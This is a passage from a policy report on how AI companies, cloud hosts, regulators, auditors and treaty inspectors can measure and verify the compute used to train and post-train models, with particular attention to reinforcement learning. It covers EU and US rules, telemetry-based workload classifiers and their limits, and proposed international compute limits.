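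The two rules can also conflict. Suppose a company pays a model's owner to fine-tune a closed model, then sells access to the result under its own brand. Control of the weights suggests that the owner is the provider, but the company has arguably had a model developed and put its name on it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that a licensee that markets a modified model under its own name may become the provider even if the modification is small. If the company sells only a product built on the model, such as a tax assistant, it is more likely to be the provider of an AI system, while the owner remains the provider of the model (Section 3.1.3). No rule settles who the provider is when the company resells the model itself.

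### What usage data do customers receive?

Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives customers most of what they need to count their training compute. The customer writes the training program and calls functions to generate text, run forward and backward passes, and update the weights. Thinking Machines runs these on its own chips, trains adapters on open models, and charges by the token, with different prices for reading prompts, generating and training. Because every rollout passes through the customer's own program, the customer can count the ones it discards. It also knows the parameter count, so it can estimate FLOP from the architecture. It doesn't know the GPU-hours, so it can't check that estimate against hardware use.

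When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to customers for its o4-mini model in May 2025, the customer supplied the tasks and a grader, and OpenAI ran the training and charged $100 per hour. The customer can't calculate the FLOP precisely from the hours billed without knowing how many chips OpenAI used.

The price does give a rough upper limit on compute. On an Nvidia H100 rented at $2 an hour and running constantly at its 8-bit peak, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the lower of the Commission's two fallback thresholds for modifiers, would cost about $9,000. That would buy about 90 hours of training at OpenAI's price. If the price at least covered the cost of renting the chips, a customer billed less than $9,000 was almost certainly below the threshold.

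Amazon offers both kinds of service through its cloud business, AWS. AWS News Feed's *Amazon SageMaker AI in 2025 a year in review part 2* (2026) describes a version of SageMaker that chooses the computing resources automatically, supports RL, charges by the token and logs training metrics. In other SageMaker jobs, the customer chooses the machines. AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* explains the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, a tool AWS has published for these jobs.

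The customer turns the meter on with one line in a settings file. During training, the meter counts the tokens, leaving out padding. At the end it writes a report with the token count, the total and trained parameters, the running time, the type of chip and two estimates of FLOP. The main estimate uses the same formula for adapters as Erben and colleagues. The other is an upper limit that assumes the chips ran at 100% of peak. In AWS's sample report the upper limit is about 100 times the main estimate, so it would be little help to a customer near a threshold. AWS describes the meter only for supervised fine-tuning, so a customer running RL would have to add the compute for the rollouts and their scoring.

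The customer also has to supply the original model's compute. If the customer leaves it blank, the meter's code always applies a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the correct threshold for a model with systemic risk is 100 times higher, as AWS's table shows. If the customer supplies a figure, the code sets the threshold at 30% of it instead of a third.

AWS's worked figures also contain mistakes:

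- It estimates that full fine-tuning of a model with 3.21 billion parameters on a million tokens takes 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, and warns that this brings the customer closer to the threshold. Its own formula gives 1.9 × 10^16. The customer would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 3.3 × 10^22.
- It puts the pre-training of Llama 3 70B at a minimum of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta has said that it used more than 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 and a line more than four times as high as the one AWS calculates.
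- The sample report lists 1.59 billion parameters for the 3.21-billion-parameter model, possibly because the software stores the weights in a compressed form. It also lists 680 million as trained, when an adapter with the settings shown would have about 2.3 million. With the right inputs, the main estimate would be nearly twice as high.

The first two mistakes would make a customer overly cautious, but the third lowers its count. None of them would matter for a small job. A customer near a threshold should recalculate the total itself, using the model developer's published parameter count.

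### A customer that knows its tokens but not the model's size

Suppose a legal software company runs RL on a closed model through its owner's interface. The owner reports that the model generated 20 billion tokens and learned from 10 billion of them, but it doesn't disclose the number of parameters, N. The company's compute is then

C ≈ 2 × N × (2 × 10^10) + 6 × N × 10^10 = 10^11 × N

If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token, the training takes 5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the fallback line of 3.3 × 10^22. If it uses 500 billion, the training takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the line. The company therefore can't tell which side of the line it is on.

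It can still work out its share of the original compute, because the same N appears in both figures. If pre-training used D_pre tokens, it took about 6 × N × D_pre FLOP. Dividing the company's compute by that gives

share ≈ (generated tokens ÷ 3 + trained tokens) ÷ D_pre

The parameter count cancels out, so this company's share is about 16.7 billion tokens divided by the number of tokens the owner used for pre-training. The share would reach a third only if the owner had used 50 billion tokens or fewer. Developers of leading models use trillions, and with 5 trillion the share is about 0.3%.

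The formula leaves out attention and the scoring of rollouts by other models. The owner may also fail to report some tokens, such as hidden reasoning. But the company's share would reach a third only if these omissions made its count about 100 times too low. The denominator also leaves out the original model's own post-training, and including it would make the share smaller.

It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this calculation. The company can estimate its share but not the original compute, so Section 3.2, read literally, requires it to use the fallback, which it can't apply without knowing N. That would be a strange result, since the Commission chose a relative threshold so that the number of parameters wouldn't affect the outcome. If the owner has said that the model has systemic risk, the company can apply the fallback without knowing N, because the fallback threshold is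 then 3.3 × 10^24 and the company would reach it only if the model used 33 trillion parameters per token.

### What a service would have to disclose

The owner could solve this by reporting each job's FLOP, but owners of closed models have a good reason to refuse. If the owner told the legal software company that its job took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the company could divide by 10^11 and learn that the model uses 200 billion parameters per token. Reporting only the share would keep the parameter count hidden but reveal roughly how much data the owner used. For instance, a share of 0.1% implies about 17 trillion tokens.

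The owner could instead confirm that all the customer's jobs on a model total less than, say, 1% of the original compute. In this example, that reveals only that the original took the equivalent of more than 1.7 trillion training tokens, which competitors would have assumed anyway. The owner could warn the customer if the total passed 1%, and again well before it reached a third. This would be enough for the one-third rule, and the owner already has the figures needed to do it.

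The AI Office could get more detail directly from the owner through a request for information, and Section 5.2 of the guidelines includes a promise to protect trade secrets. So the owner could give the exact figures to the regulator and only the conclusion to its customer.

A service that trains open models has less to keep confidential, because the parameter count is already public. It could share most of what a developer would log for its own runs, especially the tokens in discarded and unfinished rollouts. GPU-hours would be a useful check, but they could reveal the service's costs and profit margins.

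### What contracts can require

A client that hires a contractor depends most on the contract, because it has the legal duty and the contractor has the evidence. The contract should require:

- a forecast of the compute before each run, so that the client can tell whether it has to notify the Commission;
- a running total during the run, with separate figures for generation, scoring and updates;
- the client's approval before the contractor exceeds the forecast;
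- job records that identify the checkpoints at the start and end of each run;
- copies of those records for as long as the client may continue training the model.

In the invented example, if the contractor had sent only one invoice, at the end of its run, the developer would have learned the total too late to stop the run before it reached 10^26 operations.

The original provider may also need information from the customer. As Orrick points out, the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. The Commission also doesn't say who is responsible when a modification is too small to make the modifier a new provider, and Orrick infers that the original provider is. Orrick therefore advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their licences, and to make customers pay for updated documentation and for any fines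 they cause.

This advice suits commercial licences better than open ones. An open model's provider loses some exemptions under the Act if its licence restricts modification, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. It isn't clear that a duty to report compute would be allowed. Small customers of a large training service usually have to accept its standard terms, so they will get compute figures only if the service decides to give them to all its customers or a regulator requires it to.

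Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. If each entry included the compute used so far, a later modifier could look up that figure without negotiating with every earlier company.

### Does customers' fine-tuning add to the original model's total?

If the customer is the modifier, its compute doesn't count towards the original provider's total, because Section 2.2 covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. If the owner of a closed model is the modifier, all its customers' versions would belong to the same model. The owner might then have to count the compute from every job, though this is less clear.

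Suppose a closed model took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 2,000 customers each fine-tune a private version with 5 × 10^20. The fine-tuning uses 10^24 FLOP in total. Adding all of it to the original would give 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold. But one customer's training doesn't improve another's version, so it makes sense to calculate a separate total for each version, as with a version kept for internal use. Each total would then exceed the original by less than 0.01%. The Commission hasn't confirmed this method.

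If the owner merges customers' adapters into its main model or trains the next version on customers' private rollouts, however, the compute used to produce those adapters or rollouts counts.

If a single customer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model, the total for its version is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the owner counts as the modifier, it would have to notify the Commission. If the customer is the modifier, it has used only about 5% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider and nobody has to notify. Whether anyone has systemic-risk duties for this version therefore depends on a footnote about control of the weights. The owner can avoid the problem by limiting each customer to less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount left below the threshold.

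The definitions in California, New York and Illinois depend on who trained the model, or initiated the training, and who used the computing power. They don't mention control of the weights, and the three states have no rule about work done on another company's behalf. If a client pays a contractor to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the client has initiated the training and the contractor has carried it out. Either could say the other "used" the computing power, and a state could reply that both did. The same doubt applies to a training service that runs a job of that size for a customer. A cloud host has a much better defence, because it only rents out the chips and its customer decides what to run on them.

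## What can a cloud host or a regulator check from outside?

A cloud host can estimate the maximum compute a customer used, but it usually can't tell how much of that compute went into a particular model. A regulator can demand a developer's figures and check whether they are consistent, but it has few ways to find an undeclared training run. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes both jobs harder because the chips spend most of their time generating text, as they do when a finished model serves customers.

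### What a host sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what hosts already record, based on interviews with six hosts and on published privacy policies.

| Information | Does the host have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, unless the details are false |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used |
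| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | How busy the machines are and which ones work together |
| Readings from counters on the chips | Some hosts do | Utilisation |
| Code, data and model weights | No | – |

Billing records are the most reliable evidence, because they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which the customer can hardly alter. Power use is a rougher guide to compute, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic a chip does. Hosts also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can reveal that machines elsewhere are taking part in a job. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or keeping the cluster running requires it.

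### Why chip-hours give only an upper limit

A cloud host can multiply chip-hours by the chips' peak speed to get the most arithmetic a customer could have done. No single training run on those chips can have used more, so the host can calculate this upper limit without knowing what the customer was doing.

For RL, this limit can be far above the true figure. In the invented example, the contractor's September run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the chips reached 5% of peak speed when generating rollouts and 36% for everything else. The run would take about 24 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the host's upper limit would be 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost ten times the true total. At the 8-bit peak, it would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in the state laws, even though the run used less than a tenth of that amount.

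Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest that hosts assume an average utilisation, and use 34% in one example. That would bring the 16-bit estimate down to 3 × 10^25, still more than three times too high. In the same example, they estimate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s. At 34% of the 16-bit peak speed, the formula gives about 38,000, so a host that watched only for customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss some runs above the threshold.

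A host that reads the chips' own counters can estimate the total much more accurately. In the contractor's case, the counters would show average utilisation of about 10%, which gives roughly the right total. But the counters cover everything the chips did, including evaluations and unrelated projects, so even this total is an upper limit for any one model.

The upper limit is most useful for ruling customers out. An H100 running constantly at its 8-bit peak would need 1.4 million hours to do 10^25 FLOP. If a customer rented only H100s, for fewer hours than that in total, the host can be sure the customer did less than 10^25 FLOP on those chips. The model can still reach a regulatory threshold, because its total includes earlier training. Training the contractor's starting model had already taken 9.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so another 7.5 × 10^24 was enough to reach the states' threshold. The host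 would have to know the model's history, which isn't in any of the host's records.

### Telling training from inference

A host could tighten its limit by leaving out chip-hours spent on inference, which means running a model without changing its weights. To do that, it would need a way to classify workloads without reading them.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether basic chip readings are enough to identify training. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked on types of chip that were not in its training data, provided that the data covered a variety of others.

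The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the 30-second samples of other work as training. At that rate, if one sample in 20 came from training, more than a third of the classifier's alarms would be false. A host could reduce the errors by combining many samples from the same job, but this wouldn't help with a job that resembled training throughout. Heim, Fist and colleagues had already warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when an alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

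The classifier was also weaker when someone tried to disguise the training. Its accuracy averaged 92% on disguises it had not seen before, but it detected only 43% of the training in the hardest case. A company that runs its own data centre could also falsify the readings, because it controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on chips with tamper-resistant reporting, which would need new hardware protections.

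An outside sensor avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training was clearest when the software updated the weights, because the chip is then limited by its memory and draws power in a distinctive pattern. The method requires someone to install the probe, and probably continuous supervision on site. Nobody has yet shown that it works on other chips.

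### Why RL is the hard case

Neither study lists any reinforcement learning (RL) among its training runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested ordinary supervised training, fine-tuning and adapters, while Gargiulo and Kulp tested full fine-tuning, adapters and a variant that processes several batches before each update. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about RL, the kind of post-training that has grown fastest.

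RL mixes training and inference, the two activities that the classifiers try to separate. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, parameter updates took 14% of the GPU-hours and 43% of the FLOP. A host that counted only the chip time classified as training would miss more than half of the FLOP, even with a perfect classifier.

A classifier's results also depend on how the chips are arranged. In *RollVerify* (2026), the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model, so a classifier would detect training starting and stopping repeatedly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster divided into a small group of machines that updated the weights and a larger group that only generated rollouts. A classifier would correctly label the larger group's work as inference, and the host would therefore miss most of the run.

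RL also lacks some of the features that Heim, Fist and colleagues thought would help hosts recognise frontier training. In 2024, they described tens of thousands of chips running at fairly constant utilisation, with little contact with the outside world. In RL, utilisation rises and falls between stages. A model learning to use software or search the web may exchange data with other systems throughout the run, and Mellum2's developers could grade rollouts on a separate cluster.

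The pattern of requests and weight updates might be a better clue. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares rollout generation with ordinary service, in which customers' requests arrive unpredictably and the model usually stays the same for a long time. In RL, the training program launches the requests itself, and the model changes repeatedly. Each change requires sending new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. For a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters, each copy is about 800 gigabytes, and a host might notice such transfers at regular intervals. A classifier built on this pattern could be the most promising way to detect RL, but it would need testing on real runs.

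No such signal would help when one answer serves both purposes. Cursor trains its Composer models on how people use earlier versions, so an answer to a paying customer may later become training data. The chips do the same work either way, and only the developer's records show whether the answer was later used for training.

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed workload classification as an unsolved problem when it must protect customers' privacy and withstand attempts to disguise the work. The two 2026 studies made progress on ordinary training, but the problem remains open for RL.

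### When one host has only part of the project

Even a perfect classifier would cover only the chips of the host using it. The host in the contractor example saw less than 9% of the model's total compute, because the developer had pre-trained the model elsewhere months earlier. Post-training often splits compute this way, since each stage can run on a different cluster.

A developer can also spread a single stage across several data centres. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) reports that methods for training one model across distant data centres have matured rapidly since 2023. It recommends these methods for Europe, whose clusters are individually too small for frontier training. Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. This is a legitimate reason to split the work, but each data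 centre's operator would see only its own share.

Heim, Fist and colleagues recommend that hosts report in a common format so that a regulator could add up their figures. They suggest that hosts also report how fast a customer could compute, which may show that the customer is working at frontier scale before its total is large. But adding several upper limits only produces a higher upper limit. For RL, where each limit might be ten times too high, the sum could put many models above a threshold they never reached.

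The host may also have little reason to check strictly. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that such companies gain from each other's progress and could collude on false reports. They want more outside scrutiny in these cases.

### What US law has asked of hosts

The United States planned to make hosts report large training runs, but dropped the plan before it fully took effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their own runs above 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report the location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Hosts separately had to report foreign customers who used their chips to train a model with more than 10^26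 operations.

The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) set out how hosts would do this. KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking practice of checking who clients are. American hosts and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who rented only a few ordinary servers. Critics said this would invade privacy, make American hosts less competitive and do little to stop cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the rule was still only a proposal that March.

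California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered clusters above the same speed of 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work. The governor vetoed the bill, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed put their main duties on developers.

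Export controls have lasted longer. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, hosts were supposed to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign companies wanted to use their services to train powerful models. In May 2025, the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and issued a policy statement. According to Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks, the statement means that hosts may need a licence to serve Chinese-headquartered companies if the hosts know that the AI work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

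The Diffusion Rule's legal status then became unclear. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force.

The most important rule for hosts in late 2026 took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round limits on chip exports by renting chips in third countries. Chinese companies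 could previously make remote use of chips they weren't allowed to buy (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

The November rule also restored some older licence requirements, so it may have replaced parts of the Diffusion Rule. The November rule does little to help measure training compute. A host has to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer, and judge whether the compute is significant, but it doesn't have to work out how much of that compute trained a model. If an American company rents enough chips to pass 10^26 operations, probably no federal or state rule now requires the host to tell anyone.

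### The case for involving hosts, and the objections

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that cloud hosts should help enforce AI regulation, as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. Hosts would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers declare, and cut off customers that break the rules. A few large hosts serve many developers, so a regulator could check a whole industry through them. The hosts also already have much of the necessary data.

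Under their proposal, a customer that wants a very large cluster would first declare what it plans to use the cluster for. The host would compare this declaration with the results of an automatic classifier and ask questions if they didn't match. It would report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most customers' data would never leave the host.

Even this much monitoring could expose secrets. Records of chip activity contain no code or data, but the pattern of activity can reveal something about both. Customers may also fear governments more than they fear hosts. Heim, Fist and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements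 on transferring personal data to the United States. A European developer might therefore refuse to let an American host report on it.

The commercial objection to monitoring cloud hosts is that customers can move to a country that doesn't do it, and the country that monitors then loses both the business and the information. Heim, Fist and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for international standards. They suggest that for customers from allied countries, a host could report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

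The scheme's defenders respond to privacy concerns mainly by saying that it would apply only to frontier AI, which involves a small number of large companies. Privacy laws mostly protect individuals, so they place fewer limits on data about companies. This is a good answer for pre-training, which stands out by its size, but a weaker one for post-training. The EU's lower fallback threshold for a company that modifies another's model is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which can cost less than $50,000 in chip time. A host that wanted to check every customer near that threshold would have to monitor many small companies, so the scheme would no longer have the narrow scope its defenders rely on.

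Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Many new chips have a protected area that can run a program and certify the result without revealing the code or data, so a customer could use it to prove how much compute a job took. When Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote, developers had not fully tested this in production, and there had been less work on using it for training than for evaluating finished models.

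### Can a regulator check a declared total?

Erben and colleagues distinguish between two tasks for the EU's regulator. It may need to verify the total a developer has declared, or to find a training run the developer never declared.

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that help it check declared totals. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, and Article 53 requires providers to have technical documentation ready. The Commission could therefore ask for two estimates, one based on the chips and one on the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between them as evidence that something is wrong. The Commission could make a third estimate from the energy used in training, which the documentation must also include.

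These comparisons work less well for RL. A tenfold gap could come from an honest mistake about utilisation, while a developer that reported half its true total could cause a much smaller gap. Energy use has the same weakness as chip-hours, because it is a better measure of how long the chips ran than of how much arithmetic they did. A regulator should ask for a separate estimate for each stage, including token counts for discarded rollouts.

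A developer could still invent a consistent set of numbers, since it supplies all of them. Data from its host would be an independent check. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, as Erben and colleagues point out, so the EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its host for records and offers them to the Commission as proof. This could work well for a developer that wants to show it is below a threshold, because it only needs to establish an upper limit on its compute.

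Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. The method relies on the scaling laws for pre-training, so a regulator could mistake a small model with good RL for a much larger one. Such estimates can be far off. Anthropic's disclosure showed that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, a regulator has to know who has enough chips to carry them out. Hosts could identify their largest customers, as in the abandoned US plan. The regulator could also keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, energy data and satellite images. Meta, for example, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s.

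A map of clusters is much more useful for finding pre-training than post-training. The US executive order's reporting threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, but the contractor's run would need only about 34,000 for a month. The map also shows only who could have trained a model. A company with a large, fully declared cluster can run extra RL on it without changing anything on the map.

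Post-training also blurs the distinction between the two tasks. A developer may declare a model and report its pre-training correctly, but leave out an RL run it carried out six months after release. Comparing the estimates in the original documents won't reveal the omission, because those documents were correct when the developer wrote them. Asking which earlier version each saved version of the model was trained from would be a better test.

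Employees may be the best source in such cases, since several people have to approve and operate a large run. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues leave open whether those protections are enough.

### What could auditors do?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor with access to a developer's job records could recalculate the compute total and look for missing stages, which neither a host nor a distant regulator can easily do. But because the requirement covers only large frontier developers, a company that wrongly concludes its only candidate model is below 10^26 operations won't hire an auditor, and no audit will catch the mistake.

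California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess a developer's internal controls and list any failures to comply, with access to unredacted documents. A state agency would have set standards for the auditors. A similar standard could require auditors to check compute records, including those for discarded rollouts and abandoned runs.

An auditor could also test whether the records are true by repeating some of the training. Researchers have proposed this as a way to verify compliance with treaties. The developer keeps its checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps from there and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Small numerical differences are normal, so the auditor has to allow for them.

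The auditor can reduce the work by checking a random sample of the recorded segments. If a tenth of the segments were false, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. With 1,000 segments of equal size, those checks would repeat 3% of the training. A single missing run is harder to find by random sampling, so the auditor should also confirm that the checkpoints form an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the released model.

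In RL, an auditor can easily repeat the updates if the developer kept the rollouts. Repeating the generation is harder because the model picks each token partly at random, and a web page or program that it used during a rollout may have changed since. Software that speeds up generation can also slightly change the model's probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, treats this problem as central. The auditor could instead run the saved rollouts through the checkpoint to see whether that model was likely to have written them. This takes one forward pass over each rollout, which is much faster than generating it again.

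Even a perfect match would leave out the discarded rollouts, because they never affected the weights. In the contractor's run, they accounted for 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a quarter of the total. To count them, an auditor would have to check the generation servers' logs, or rerun a checkpoint on a sample of the tasks and estimate what share of its attempts the developer would have discarded.

Repeating training also gives the auditor access to a developer's most valuable secrets, so the auditor would probably have to work on the developer's own machines. Erben and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that would record activity on the chips and let inspectors examine the logs. They note that the technology isn't available yet and that the system would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

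### Treaty limits on post-training

Some researchers want an international treaty to ban the largest training runs altogether, and one proposal has a separate limit for post-training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals. Four of them set limits on training compute:

- Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. They would monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s.
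- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban training above 10^25 FLOP.
- Miotti and colleagues would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. They would also require one for modifications that make a model more capable, without setting a FLOP figure for them.
- Aguirre would also ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25.

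The other four proposals deal with methods of verification and leave the limits open.

A limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training is very low. At an average utilisation of 13%, as in the 70-billion-parameter example, an RL run of that size takes about 216,000 H100-hours, or nine days on 1,000 chips, and costs about $430,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The limit might still allow a large gain in ability. Assuming the same utilisation, the RL that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. The treaty would have stopped that project during pre-training, which took far more than 10^24 FLOP.

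Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: controlling what monitored chips do, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first problem to remain solvable however low the limit is. Under the strictest proposal, every AI chip would be in a monitored building with inspectors, cameras, and sensors for power and network traffic. Developers would have to declare their work, and inspectors would repeat some of it. If the inspectors weren't satisfied, they could switch the chips off.

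Inspectors could probably enforce a post-training limit inside such a building, but the treaty would allow people to keep using existing models, and the generation stage of RL looks like that permitted use. If inspectors could recognise only the parameter updates, a run like the 70-billion-parameter example would reach about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total before they had counted 10^23. To count the generation stage too, they would have to trace what happens to the model's answers, which is much more intrusive than measuring power. Switching off any chips whose use they couldn't verify would also work, but it would stop a lot of harmless activity.

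Outside monitored buildings, detection tools aren't good enough for a limit this low. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. Below that size, detection quickly becomes unreliable. In the one satellite study they rely on, the classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the size they estimate can usually be found, could pass the post-training limit in little more than a week.

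This is a practical problem because many chips are untracked. Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. These figures exclude consumer graphics cards. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than open research can, so the limit of detection could be lower than 10,000.

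Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a few companies make the essential parts and machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adding a global chip register, checks on customers, and chips that need a licence to keep running, although they admit some of the hardware isn't ready. These measures could stop the stock of hidden chips from growing, but they wouldn't find chips people already have. A 10^23 limit could therefore be enforced mainly against parties that had declared their chips when the treaty began.
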